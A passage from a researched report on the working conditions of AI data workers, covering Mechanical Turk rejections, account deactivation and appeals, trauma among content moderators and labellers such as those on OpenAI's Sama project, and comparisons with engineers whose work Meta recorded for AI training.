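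Amazon told workers that clients alone approved or rejected their tasks, and that they should take any questions to the client. But Amazon calculated the approval rate, and it counted every rejection, whether or not the client had a good reason. A mistake by one client could therefore prevent a worker from getting work from others.

Workers can risk rejection over trivial mistakes. CloudResearch's *Rejecting Workers*, a guide for researchers who run studies on Mechanical Turk, warns that people sometimes submit their worker ID instead of the completion code, and advises researchers to check the data before rejecting anyone. Turkopticon's *Open Letter to Amazon Mturk*, from a group of workers on the platform, describes rejections after clients made errors and after a client cancelled a study at the last minute. Another client gave only "Wrong Answer" as the reason.

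The damage is greatest when a client rejects many tasks at once. *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi, 2021) reports that some clients did this when they didn't get the results they expected, and that these mass rejections lowered the approval rates of good and bad workers alike.

A worker with 1,000 approvals and no rejections has an approval rate of 100%. If a client then rejects 30 of their tasks at once, the rate falls to 97.1% (1,000 ÷ 1,030), and the worker loses access to tasks from any client who requires at least 98%. A 98% rate takes 49 approvals for each rejection, so the worker needs 1,470 approvals to regain access, 470 more than they have. Those approvals have to come from clients who accept a lower rate.

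The 30 small tasks may pay only a few dollars, so losing access can easily be worse than losing the pay. Workers with a long history are less affected, since the same 30 rejections would lower the approval rate to 99.7% for someone with 10,000 earlier approvals, but to 76.9% for a newcomer with 100. Turkopticon's petition to Amazon, *End the Harm of Mass Rejections*, proposed counting only the first ten rejections a day when a client rejects everything. This would have left the worker with 1,000 approvals at 99%.

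Non-payment is common on other platforms too. Fairwork surveyed 776 people in 100 countries who worked through 16 platforms, and 31% had experienced it. Some of them were translators or designers, so the figure doesn't apply to data workers alone. An account of organising by African data workers, published by the website Bot Populi, also mentions late payment and rejections without a clear reason. But platforms can prevent some of this. Clickworker and Prolific both earned Fairwork's point for ensuring that workers are paid for completed work, partly because clients have to deposit the money in advance.

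### Deactivation and appeal

Deactivation means closing a worker's account, which ends access to work and sometimes to pay already earned. Low scores or signs of fraud can lead to it. One such sign is logging in through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a person's location. GIZ found that a person, software or both may make the decision. The worker typically sees a short notice and can't tell how the decision was made.

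In the American survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, although the figure also appears in the survey's text as "nearly a quarter". Of those suspended, 88% went unpaid during the suspension. One former Outlier worker logged in one February and found the account suspended for "violating community guidelines". The support team replied with what looked like a standard email that did not address the case. The worker then wrote to a favourite manager, mainly to say goodbye, and three months later that manager got the account restored. The worker concluded that an automated system had flagged the account for no reason and that nobody had looked at it until then.

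The worker is only guessing at what set off the suspension, but it lasted three months because there was no proper appeal. The worker got back in by knowing someone, which most people on a task platform can't do. Suspension can also freeze money that people have already earned. One worker told the survey team about a man who lost his account with nearly $1,000 in it and got the account back only two years later.

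Good figures on how often platforms wrongly remove data workers are hard to find. The closest ones cover people who drive, deliver or shop for customers through an app. Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 of these workers in Texas in 2023 for *The Gig Trap* (2025). Forty had been deactivated at least once, and nearly half of those said the platform later cleared them of wrongdoing. Human Rights Watch sees this as a sign of a high error rate, but the finding rests on fewer than 20 people, who were not from a random sample. The real error rate could also be higher, because some wrongly removed workers never get the decision reversed.

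Appeals seem to be weakest on the platforms that specialise in data work. Of the 16 platforms that Fairwork rated, eight met its standard for due process, which includes a way to contest disciplinary decisions and to reach a human being. All eight are mainly marketplaces for freelancers or translators. The ones best known for data work did not earn the point:

| Platform | Fairwork's score out of 10 | Point for due process |
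|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 5 | No |
| Appen | 3 | No |
| Remotasks | 2 | No |
| Clickworker | 1 | No |
| Mechanical Turk | 0 | No |

Fairwork withholds a point when it does not find enough evidence, so some of these platforms may have had an appeals process that fell short of the standard or that they did not document. Mechanical Turk, for example, let people who failed an identity check upload documents and appeal. But an appeals process is of little use to workers who haven't heard of it, and 40% of the people Fairwork surveyed did not know of any way to appeal.

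Office workers may have clearer rights. At Appen's office in the Philippines, employees can challenge a quality audit that affects their score, and they have five working days to submit a written appeal against a dismissal. Appen updated both procedures during Fairwork's assessment. Human Rights Watch (2026) has since called on governments to include similar protections in an international treaty on platform work, including accessible ways to challenge a company's decisions and information on how it calculates pay.

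### The case for these controls

Platforms have good reasons to check on workers. If some of the labels are wrong, the model will learn from them. Mechanical Turk once had more than 500,000 people signed up, and Appen claims to have over a million. Clients cannot know all these people, and checking every label by hand would mean doing the work twice.

Some workers also cheat. Edelman, Moss and Rosenzweig, writing for CloudResearch, take seriously researchers' reluctance to reject work but argue that dishonest participants exploit the system when clearly fraudulent answers go unpunished. Amazon Mechanical Turk explained on its blog that Amazon wanted to know where workers really lived because it had to send them the right tax forms and because many clients wanted workers from a particular state or country.

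Cheating and self-defence can be hard to tell apart. GIZ describes a worker who faced removal from a platform and kept working through relatives' accounts. Identity checks are meant to prevent this, but the worker may have had no way to contest the removal. Others use VPNs because an account in a richer country can bring better-paid tasks.

Pawloski said that platforms defended their silence about suspensions as a way to keep scammers from learning how to avoid detection. "We deserve to be told why we are losing our livelihood," she answered. The argument for secrecy is strong for test items, which would be useless if workers could recognise them, but much weaker once someone has lost their account. A platform could tell the person which rule they broke without revealing how it found out, and a human could review the case before pay stops.

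Some intermediaries have added such safeguards and can still reject bad work. CloudResearch changed its software so that researchers can reject submissions only manually, one at a time. The platforms in Fairwork's study made 56 changes after its previous report. Many were new clauses in their terms of service, and it will take time to see whether the changes make any difference to workers.

### Flexible work

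Many data workers want to keep these jobs. Respondents to the American survey liked being able to work from home, take breaks and choose their hours, and 34% reported a disability. One contractor had gone back to online work after catching Covid three times while working on a campus. A Telus employee in Pennsylvania worked while her daughter played or napped, because she couldn't afford childcare.

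Krystal Kauffman started on Mechanical Turk in 2015, when an illness forced her to work from home, and came to rely on it as a full-time job. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) recalls that Amazon and its supporters used to answer complaints by saying the platform was never meant to provide full-time work, while others said workers chose to accept the low pay. She writes that she "had no meaningful choice". In Fairwork's survey, 58% of respondents said online platform work was their main source of income.

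Platforms could let workers choose their own hours and still tell them why they were suspended, though they often present flexibility and insecurity as a package. The waiting and the timers take away some of the freedom that attracts people to the work, since someone who gets up at 3 a.m. to catch a good task is not really setting their own schedule. Those who most need to work from home have the fewest other jobs to turn to, so a mistaken suspension will probably hurt them more than most.

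## How disturbing material harms moderators and labellers

Data work can harm workers' health as well as their income. Moderators watch footage of killings and child abuse so that a social network can remove it, and labellers view or read similar material so that a model can learn to recognise it. Moderators report more distress in surveys than the general population does, and the material is probably one cause. It is less clear how many become seriously ill, or whether an algorithm is to blame.

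### How the material reaches people

On a social network, a post usually reaches a moderator after a user reports it or an AI system flags it as possibly harmful. Software can't settle every case, because the meaning of a post may depend on local culture or coded language. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports that moderators often have to decide within 10 to 30 seconds, sometimes thousands of times in a shift. Some of the posts they review are harmless, such as spam, and others show violence or sexual abuse. Moderators who have to work faster see more of both kinds in a day.

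UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* argues that AI adds to this burden because moderators still have to identify the most disturbing posts and also review the software's mistakes. That is plausible, but a filter that removes obvious atrocities without human review spares moderators from seeing them. The overall effect depends on which posts the filter sends to moderators.

Labellers who help build a filter for disturbing material may see a higher proportion of it than moderators do. A model learns to detect descriptions of torture from labelled examples, so the client has to collect many such descriptions and pay people to read them.

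### The OpenAI project at Sama

OpenAI needed a filter of this kind for ChatGPT. An earlier model, GPT-3, had learned from hundreds of billions of words taken from the internet and sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist text. Cleaning up those words by hand would have taken hundreds of people decades, according to *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023). So OpenAI decided to train a second model to detect toxic text, and from November 2021 it sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama in Nairobi for labelling. Some described child sexual abuse, murder or suicide in graphic detail.

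Perrigo, a reporter for *Time*, interviewed four of the workers and read hundreds of pages of internal documents. About three dozen people worked on the project in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Most had a basic salary of about $170 a month. They got about $70 more because the content was explicit, plus commission for speed and accuracy.

Three Sama workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. In *‘It’s destroyed me completely’* (Rowe, 2023), Mophat Okinyi, a quality analyst on the project, says he viewed up to 700 a day. Analysts checked other people's labels, which may explain his higher figure. Without any breaks, 70 passages would leave almost eight minutes each, 250 about two minutes, and 700 about 46 seconds. Since the passages ran from around 100 words to well over 1,000, workers at the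 higher rates could only have skimmed the longest.

Workers could not always label a text by skimming it. One had to decide whether a story that began with a rape still counted as sexual violence when the victim later started to respond. She asked OpenAI's researchers, but the document Perrigo saw contains no answer.

All four workers told Perrigo that the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. In TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*, Okinyi described insomnia, depression and panic attacks, and said his wife left him after seeing how he had changed. These accounts come from a few people and are not backed by medical records, but the symptoms they describe are similar.

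In February 2022, Sama also began to collect violent and sexual images for OpenAI, some of them illegal in the United States. OpenAI said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse and blamed a miscommunication. Within weeks, Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. It moved most of the labellers to lower-paid projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. In a meeting, human resources staff told the labellers that Sama no longer wanted to expose employees to such content. "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families," one worker said. Workers said their managers gave another reason, an investigation by *Time* into Sama's moderation work for Facebook.

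### What trainers of newer models see and write

Generative models have created a demand for people to label other kinds of disturbing material. In an AFP story carried by CTV News, Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, described labelling thousands of crime scene photographs for a system that was to write autopsy reports. He said labellers had to zoom in on dead people's wounds and outline them, and that nobody offered them mental health support.

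Other trainers have to produce the disturbing material themselves. In lawsuits against Scale AI, workers said they had to talk to a chatbot about how to commit suicide or how to poison someone. People who do this kind of testing, called red-teamers, look for ways around a model's safety rules, record any harmful answer they get and try again. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, a paper on their mental health, points out that moderators review harmful content that already exists, while red-teamers have to think up ways to create it. Some red-teamers are employees of technology companies, including Meta, rather than outsourced workers.

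Sama stopped moderating content and labelling text in March 2023 to concentrate on images and video, but its staff still encountered sensitive footage. In February 2026, Sama workers reported labelling apparently private recordings from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, including footage of people having sex. Meta ended its contract with Sama about two months later, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026).

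### Surveys of moderators

Spence and DeMarco provide some of the best evidence on how common distress is. They surveyed moderators at an international company in the entertainment industry, and 160 of about 200 took part. The high response rate is important because people with symptoms may be the keenest to answer an open online survey. Participants filled in the CORE-10, ten questions about anxiety, depression, trauma and daily functioning over the past week. Scores run from 0 to 40, and a score of 13 or more is associated with clinical depression.

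| Group | Moderate to severe distress | Score of 13 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators at one company | 24.4% | 33.8% |
| Moderators in an earlier anonymous online survey | 34.6% | 47.6% |
| British students | 17.2% | – |

The company's moderators scored an average of 10.7, compared with 4.7 in a general population sample of 535 adults. Rates were lower at this company than in the open, anonymous survey, which may be because distressed people were more likely to answer that survey. But the two groups also differed in age, sex and location, which could also explain the lower rates.

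Neither comparison group closely matches the moderators, who were about 30 years old on average and mostly lived in Asia, where people may answer such questions differently. Spence and DeMarco didn't survey customer support staff at the same company, who would have been a better comparison. But 89 of the moderators had worked in customer support, and half of them said their wellbeing had improved since the move. Moderation may therefore be less harmful than some other jobs at this company, at least for people who chose to switch and stayed.

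Comparing moderators with one another gives better evidence of the material's effects. Those who saw content they found distressing every day scored 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it even less often. They also had more symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering. Spence and DeMarco call this a dose–response effect. However, the two gaps are similar, so nearly all of the difference is between daily exposure and any less frequent exposure.

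These differences remained after adjusting for age, sex, location and time in the job, but they don't prove that the material caused the distress. Moderators answered the survey only once, and they reported on content that they themselves found distressing. Someone who is already anxious or depressed may find more of the same queue distressing. About a third of the 46 people with daily exposure had scores in the healthy or low range, so even frequent exposure doesn't make everyone ill.

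This company's moderators may also have had less distressing work than most. Hate speech was the material they most often reported, and 44% saw distressing content less than once a month or never. The results may therefore underestimate the harm to people who review mainly graphic violence.

### Claimants and volunteers

Much higher figures come from a lawsuit in Kenya by former Facebook moderators against Meta and Sama. In December 2024, the moderators' lawyers filed psychiatric assessments by Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital. Stockwell (2024) reported in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* that 144 of the 185 claimants had volunteered for an assessment. Kanyanya classed 81% of those 144 as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a condition in which people relive a terrible event through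 nightmares or flashbacks and avoid reminders of it.

About 117 of the claimants assessed had severe PTSD. Even if none of the 41 who were not assessed had it, the rate among all claimants would still be 63%. But people who had become ill had more reason to join the lawsuit, so the figure can't be applied to Facebook moderators in general. The assessments do not support the broader claim by Martha Dark of Foxglove, which supports the case, that the work causes lifelong PTSD in "almost everyone who moderates" Facebook.

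They are more useful as evidence of what caused the illness in individual cases. One moderator had nightmares about the content, and another developed a fear of dotted patterns after seeing a picture of maggots crawling out of a decomposing hand. Kanyanya said in an affidavit quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that many were still in a precarious emotional state about a year after they stopped moderating. The moderators had also lost their jobs and gone to court by then, which could have prolonged their distress, though unemployment is unlikely to explain a fear of dotted patterns.

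Psychiatrists in Barcelona have also described a moderator with PTSD from the work (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024, *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*). A single case can show that moderation may lead to PTSD, but not how often it does.

*Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), by the non-governmental organisation Equidem, is often cited alongside these studies, though it is based on interviews. It reports cases of PTSD and drug dependence among the 113 moderators and labellers interviewed in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. The interviews give a good picture of the problems workers face, but without a known sampling frame or a comparison group they can't show how common these problems are. OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence to support the claims, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025).

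Pidoux and colleagues analysed a questionnaire that the African Content Moderators Union sent out, which mostly reached former moderators in Kenya. Of the 63 people who answered a question about problems at work, 56 reported low pay, 54 high emotional stress and 47 a lack of psychological support. Most respondents were unemployed, and people in touch with a union may have had worse experiences than their colleagues. Still, the answers suggest that even highly stressed workers don't see the material as their only grievance.

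### Warnings, blurring and counselling

Scale AI told AFP that it always warns workers about sensitive topics in advance and lets them stop a task at any time. Former workers on the OpenAI project said nobody had adequately warned them how brutal the texts would be, according to the extract in Jerz's post *‘It’s destroyed me completely’*. OpenAI said it had understood that Sama's workers could opt out without penalty.

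Opting out of disturbing material is only a real choice for workers who can afford to lose the pay. The explicit content bonus at Sama was worth about 40% of a junior labeller's basic salary, and labellers lost it when they moved to other projects. Some moderators can't opt out because they can't skip items in their queue.

Meta said moderators can set their review tool to show graphic images blurred or in black and white. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier studies in which blurring and filters reduced negative feelings without making the work less efficient. In another experiment, moderators saw cute or awe-inspiring pictures during their breaks, and those with more than two years' experience reported more stress. Blurring is therefore more promising, though it doesn't help people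 who have to read descriptions of abuse.

Counselling is the measure companies mention most often. Meta says it requires its contractors to provide round-the-clock, on-site support from trained practitioners. Sama said workers on the OpenAI project could see licensed therapists at any time, individually or in groups. The four workers Perrigo interviewed said the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of the pressure to be productive. Managers refused one worker's repeated requests for individual sessions. In a later petition, quoted in ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*, former workers said they had no psychosocial support at all.

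The evidence that counselling works is mixed. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, the roughly two-thirds of moderators who used their company's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma than those who didn't, but their general distress and wellbeing were no better. This comparison could hide a benefit if moderators in a worse state were more likely to seek help. Three in ten had at least some concern about confidentiality, and they were more distressed. Most respondents did say the service made them feel heard or valued.

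Savio and colleagues, who work for the outsourcing firm TaskUs, studied its programme for moderators of highly graphic material. The firm gave 311 moderators paid time to learn coping skills, such as ways to calm the nervous system. Their average secondary traumatic stress hardly changed over more than a year, and burnout became slightly worse. The average stress score was 21.1 in the first three months, 21.5 after about eight months and 21.2 after about 14, on a scale from 10 to 50 where anything up to 22 counts as low.

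The result is encouraging, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether the programme caused it. TaskUs screens applicants psychologically before hiring them. All 311 participants had stayed long enough to answer a second survey at least five months into the job, so anyone who quit earlier because of the material is missing. Only 131 answered the third and final survey. Their average stress score at the start was 20.2, while the published averages imply about 21.8 for the other 180. Some of the 180 had joined too late for a third survey, but others may have left because they were struggling.

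Fairwork interviewed 32 people for a 2025 assessment of Sama and found that wellness sessions could fall outside paid hours. Sama then agreed to count the sessions as working time, and it added mental health conditions caused by work to its policy on illness and injury. Workers are more likely to use support if they don't lose pay or miss a target.

Most of these measures help people cope with the material without reducing how much of it they see. Spence and DeMarco also recommend that moderators take compulsory breaks and rotate between types of content. If daily exposure is the main danger, rotation could protect people even with the same total amount of material.

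### Whether an algorithm causes this harm

The case for calling this harm algorithmic is stronger for moderators than for labellers. A detection system puts a disturbing post in the moderator's queue, and other software may track how quickly the moderator deals with it. These systems can work as intended and still make the moderator ill, which fits Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's definition of harm. If frequent exposure causes the harm, software that speeds up the work can make it worse.

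Software can also set the pace of work directly. Sama has introduced an automated system that calculates daily targets from a team's average performance, which the company says will keep targets in line with normal working hours. But if the target were simply the average, roughly half the team would miss it on a typical day, and their efforts to catch up would raise the next target. Sama no longer does moderation, but the same method in a moderation office could steadily increase workers' exposure to disturbing material.

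AI is connected to the harm labellers suffer because it creates the demand for their work. Without a model to train, Kanyugi and his colleagues would have had no reason to outline wounds in thousands of photographs. *Meta's AI Smart Glasses Lead to Worker Harm and Privacy Violations* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, takes a similarly broad view of AI's role, classifying the smart glasses case as an AI incident partly because the footage was used in training.

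However, the material itself harms workers, whoever assigns it. Police officers, social workers and lawyers can also develop secondary trauma from their work, even without an algorithm. Human managers can enforce the pace too. One manager in the study by Pidoux and colleagues had to make his team meet a quota of 50 tasks a day, and did so by pressuring them directly.

The OpenAI project fits the definition of algorithmic harm especially badly. The filter could not have injured the labellers by working as intended, because they were still producing the examples needed to build it. OpenAI sent the texts, but said it set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and mental health support. Red-teaming is harder to exclude from the definition, because the model itself writes the disturbing answer, although a person provokes it.

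Moderators often face harm from the material and from control at the same time. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, describes reports from TikTok moderators in Colombia who faced surveillance, pay deductions and very demanding targets while watching violent content without psychological support. To separate the two harms, researchers would have to compare moderators who see the same material under different targets or managers. None of the studies described here does this. The evidence so far best fits the view that the material causes most of the injury and that software makes it worse in some moderation jobs.

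Leaving this harm out would weaken Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's argument considerably. It would lose most of its medical evidence, and the Kenyan moderators' lawsuit would no longer be a clear example of people acting against harm from an algorithm. The argument would have to rest on lost pay, closed accounts and the stress of monitoring, where the evidence about data workers comes largely from volunteers. Including the harm strengthens the argument but broadens it from a claim about what algorithms do to workers to one about the dangers of producing and running AI systems. The remedies also differ, since a right to appeal against automated decisions would help someone who has lost an account unfairly, while a moderator with flashbacks needs treatment and less exposure.

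## Whether trainers are more exposed than designers

Trainers probably suffer more than designers from algorithmic management and disturbing material. It is less clear that they are more likely to lose their work to AI, because technology companies are also cutting their own staff, and at least one has recorded its employees to train models. Contracts, low pay and weak labour law explain much of the gap between the two groups, but not all of it.

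Nedzhvetskaya and Tan offer little evidence that trainers are more exposed than designers. They write that algorithms often govern trainers' work, citing a study of Uber drivers, and that designers may not be subject to harm themselves. Nobody appears to have asked data workers and engineers the same questions, so a comparison has to combine separate surveys of the two groups.

### Control by software

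Most workers are not managed by software to any great extent. According to Eurofound's *A new world of work*, 17% of European workers said in 2024 that a computer program monitored their performance to a large or some extent, and 16% said that one allocated their tasks. In the American survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69% of data workers had to meet an estimated time for each task. The surveys asked different questions, and the American sample was not random. But whether a job has time limits is a matter of fact rather than opinion, so the sampling is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

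Software also evaluates some people in the technology industry. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) describes a representative survey of working-age people in every EU country. Professionals and managers were among the least likely to have software set their shifts, instructions or pace. Automated ranking and rewards were most common among clerical workers, but information and communication technology was one of the four sectors where they were most common. That sector employs support staff as well as programmers, so the result doesn't show how often software scores engineers.

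The consequences of monitoring differ more clearly. Automated systems closely monitored Facebook's moderators, who could lose their jobs over a few errors in a week, according to Platformer. When Meta began recording its own employees' computer use in 2026, it promised not to use the data in performance reviews.

Recording alone, such as logging keystrokes, may do relatively little damage compared with what an employer does with the records. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) used the same EU survey and found that monitoring of computer activity had modest negative associations with job quality, or none. Cameras, wearable sensors and GPS tracking were associated with less autonomy and more intense work. These are correlations, and European workers have legal protections that many data workers lack.

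Meta's employees also knew who had made the rule. When one asked about opting out, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." Employees could at least argue with him, and they later won pauses and exemptions. By contrast, the Outlier worker suspended for three months never got a proper explanation, and few respondents to the American survey found the standards for keeping their job completely clear.

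Leaving can be hard for data workers too. One who rated answers for Google through a subcontractor said a non-disclosure agreement prevented workers from detailing their experience on a résumé. GIZ found that such agreements also routinely stop workers from reporting harm or seeking redress.

### Disturbing material

The gap between trainers and designers is probably widest for disturbing material, because companies hire moderators and labellers to look at it so that others don't have to. An engineer who builds a filter may open some examples, but can do much of the work with labels and error rates. Designers are not entirely protected, since some red-teamers are employees of technology companies, but no survey shows how many of them see such material or how often.

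Among the American data workers, 70% said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they refused to sign. A Telus worker who had watched videos of people dying said that opting out might leave them with no tasks. A worker writing in Stanford Social Innovation Review described a disturbing task on Mechanical Turk that came without a content warning or a later offer of counselling.

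In the survey, 62% of respondents said their employer provided no mental health support, and only 1% had a time limit on sensitive work. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at the outsourcing firm Accenture, proposed that workers spend at most six months to a year in such roles, then move to other work at the same pay.

### Replacement by AI

Data workers can lose work to a system because they have trained it well. Developers use raters' comparisons of chatbot answers to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. The reward model can score far more answers than the raters could. Developers still need people to check its predictions and judge new kinds of tasks, but not to make every comparison.

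Labelling can change in a similar way. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* describes annotators in sub-Saharan Africa who traced the outlines of objects in images and videos until software took over part of the task. This might make annotators' work easier, or it might reduce their paid hours or raise their targets, depending on how the employer uses the time saved.

In the American survey, 52% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other workers' jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. One worker in Texas had rated "AI tasks that were literally about rating AI tasks". Kirk said her client had cut its style guidelines from 400 to around 200, apparently because its AI tool couldn't check them all. A company that is willing to lower its standards can replace workers with a model that isn't yet as good as they are.

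Kirk's job had also become worse while she still had it. She said the writers seemed to spend a quarter of their day handling complaints about errors. They had to search through old versions to prove that the client's tool had made the mistakes, and then fix them anyway.

These beliefs don't show that data workers are losing jobs faster than other people. Wilkins's *Research Finds That AI Has Already Replaced Work for 20 Percent* reports an Epoch AI and Ipsos poll in which one in five full-time American workers said AI had already taken over parts of their job. Those workers were reporting lost tasks, while the 36% were predicting the loss of whole jobs. Data workers see what models can do but not their clients' staffing plans. One senior rater in the survey thought AI could never truly replace their skills. TechEquity's *White-Collar Bloodbath or AI-Washing* (2026), a review of 28 widely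 cited studies of job losses from AI, found many methodological caveats and significant gaps in the data.

No developer appears to publish how much of its rating or moderation work is now done by models. GlobalLogic has laid off raters and TikTok has laid off moderators, but companies also cut jobs to save money or move the work elsewhere, so the layoffs alone don't show that models replaced these workers. Half the survey's respondents had been with their employer for a year or less. When a project ends, workers may never learn whether the client had enough data, had found a cheaper supplier or had trained a model to do the work.

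Demand for some trainers is still strong. In December 2026, experts were offered up to $300 an hour, which suggests that developers want judgements their models can't supply. One respondent in California was training a model to make hiring decisions like a recruiter's. But expertise doesn't guarantee secure work. A worker with a PhD said the employer sought out biology experts and later gave them the same tasks as people without advanced degrees.

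Designers are losing jobs too. Platformer reported in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of Google's new code, according to the company. The same month, Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and leave 6,000 open positions unfilled. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told investors that one very talented person could now complete some projects that used to need big teams.

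Not all of those jobs were in engineering, and AI may not have taken over the work. Meta planned to spend up to $135 billion that year on AI infrastructure, so it may have cut staff partly to pay for AI. The cuts came only weeks after Meta announced its programme to record employees' computer use, so the recordings are unlikely to have caused them. By September, Meta had not said whether it had used the data to train any model, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

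The evidence therefore doesn't show which group is more likely to be replaced. Being replaced is probably worse for data workers, who have less to fall back on. A quarter of the survey's respondents relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

### Contracts and labour law

The main rival explanation is that trainers are vulnerable before any software is used. Technology companies subcontract the work, often to places with low wages and weak labour law, and the people who take it may have few other options because of poverty, migration or illness. An algorithm then passes on pressure that a human manager would otherwise apply.

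*The Exploited Labor Behind AI*, from DAIR, a research institute founded by Timnit Gebru, points out that companies recruit refugees and gig workers for data work, and that these groups are among the first to face harm from AI surveillance and weapons. If so, trainers are more exposed partly because companies recruit them from groups that are already more exposed.

Contracts can also create a gap without any algorithm. Logic, a technology magazine, reported that at the time of the 2018 employee walkout, Google's contract and temporary staff made up more than half of its workforce, earned less than permanent employees and had fewer benefits. They also faced a greater risk of retaliation if they reported sexual harassment.

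People work on Google projects at GlobalLogic under different contracts. Some are GlobalLogic employees, and others work for at least seven subcontractors. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, the subcontractors' temporary staff get no paid holidays or vacation, and their independent contractors get no paid time off, even when they are ill. If these workers all use much the same software, the software can't be the reason some of them lose pay when they are sick.

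The wider survey also found large differences by contract:

| Contract | Share of respondents | Median hourly pay | Not paid for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent contractor | 19% | $20.50 | 56% |
| Full-time employee | 36% | $21.00 | 10% |
| Part-time employee | 45% | $14.60 | – |

Full-time employees were much less likely than contractors to train without pay. But part-time employees earned the least per hour, so an employment contract doesn't guarantee better wages. The contractors' median hourly pay is based on only 21 people, some of whom may be specialists.

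The law's effect is clearer in the case of Meta's recording programme. Meta introduced the software in the United States, but European privacy law and worker protections kept it from doing so in Europe. Exposure therefore differed among employees of the same company depending on where they worked.

A union contract can also protect workers. In 2024, Google Help contractors at Accenture won an agreement that bans software for monitoring keystrokes and mouse movements. In 2026, Meta's much better-paid engineers had no such protection.

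However, vulnerable workers aren't necessarily managed by software. In the EU survey, workers in elementary occupations, such as cleaners and labourers, were among the least likely to take directions from an algorithm. Software can manage data workers closely because they do almost all their work on a screen.

Fairwork rated data-work platforms lower on due process than marketplaces for freelancers and translators. Contracts also don't explain this gap, since both kinds of platform generally treat workers as self-employed, so a platform's own rules must matter too.

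On Mechanical Turk, the software added to workers' existing weakness. Rejections by one client lowered a worker's approval rate, which could lose the worker tasks from other clients, and an ordinary subcontract has no equivalent. The contract allowed Amazon to close an account without the protections an employee would have, and the software made it cheap to manage people on those terms. The rival explanation, that software only passes on an existing weakness, is stronger in an outsourcing office, where a supervisor can enforce the same quota.

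### When companies train AI on their own staff

Meta's programme brought some designers closer to the position of trainers. More than 1,800 employees signed the petition against it, according to Business Standard. That is about 2% of Meta's workforce before the layoffs, although the company recorded only its US staff. Employees worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that the data would help build their replacements.

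Meta's employees had more means of resisting than most data workers. News Times' *Meta faces pushback over tracking employee clicks and keystrokes for AI training* (2026) reports that their petition and flyers cited the National Labor Relations Act, which protects US employees who organise for better conditions. The Act doesn't cover independent contractors, so most people on task platforms can't rely on it. Some of Meta's British staff also began a union drive with United Tech and Allied Workers.

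Meta paused the programme in June but has not cancelled it, and has indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned. That would be an improvement, as long as managers didn't penalise people who refused.

Other companies have a reason to try something similar. Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI and now leads Meta's superintelligence team. In 2024, he said that a lack of data was the biggest obstacle to many of the abilities developers wanted, and that good data for training agents was not readily available. Records of people doing office work could provide some of that data, and employers already have access to them.

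Google also bought data from Spirit Airlines, which shut down in May 2026. *AI Companies Have Found a New Way to Buy Your Data* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Google paid $10 million for the airline's internal data, to use in product development and AI training. The records included emails, Microsoft Teams chats and data on employees' productivity. The flight attendants' union and six other unions objected, and they got health, disciplinary and alcohol-testing records excluded. Google also agreed not to try to identify individuals. These protections cover all former employees, including those who weren't in a union.

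A court-appointed ombudsman had examined the risks to Spirit's 97 million customers but not the risks to its employees. Without the unions, the staff might have had less protection than the passengers. The flight attendants were also trainers only in a broad sense, because they supplied data by doing their ordinary jobs and neither agreed to train a model nor were paid to do so.

The gap between trainers and designers is therefore narrowing in some respects, mainly because conditions for designers are getting worse. Some engineers are now recorded at work and fear being replaced, but there is little sign that they lose pay over test items or review violent content all day. Many also still protest about harm to other people. Google DeepMind's British staff decided to unionise in 2026 partly because they were concerned about supplying AI to militaries, according to IPS Journal's *The tech workers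 building AI are scared of it too*.

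## How a grievance becomes collective action, and what prevents it

Harm at work is far more common than collective action against it. *Workers of the Internet unite?* (Wood, Lehdonvirta and Graham, 2018) reports that Mechanical Turk once had more than 500,000 people signed up, but only about 30 seem to have joined the 2014 email campaign to Jeff Bezos. Many of the accounts were inactive, but far more than 30 people must have had low pay to complain about.

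The gap between grievance and collective action also exists outside data work. Nearly half of US workers say they would join a union if they had the chance, according to *Who's Got the Power?* (2026), a report by two American advocacy groups, EPIC and NIWR. *The rise of the 'union curious'* (Ahlquist, Grumbach and Kochan, 2024) found that Americans had become more willing to vote for a union while membership kept falling. A grievance is therefore often not enough to make workers organize, even when they like the idea of a union.

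### Free riders and resources

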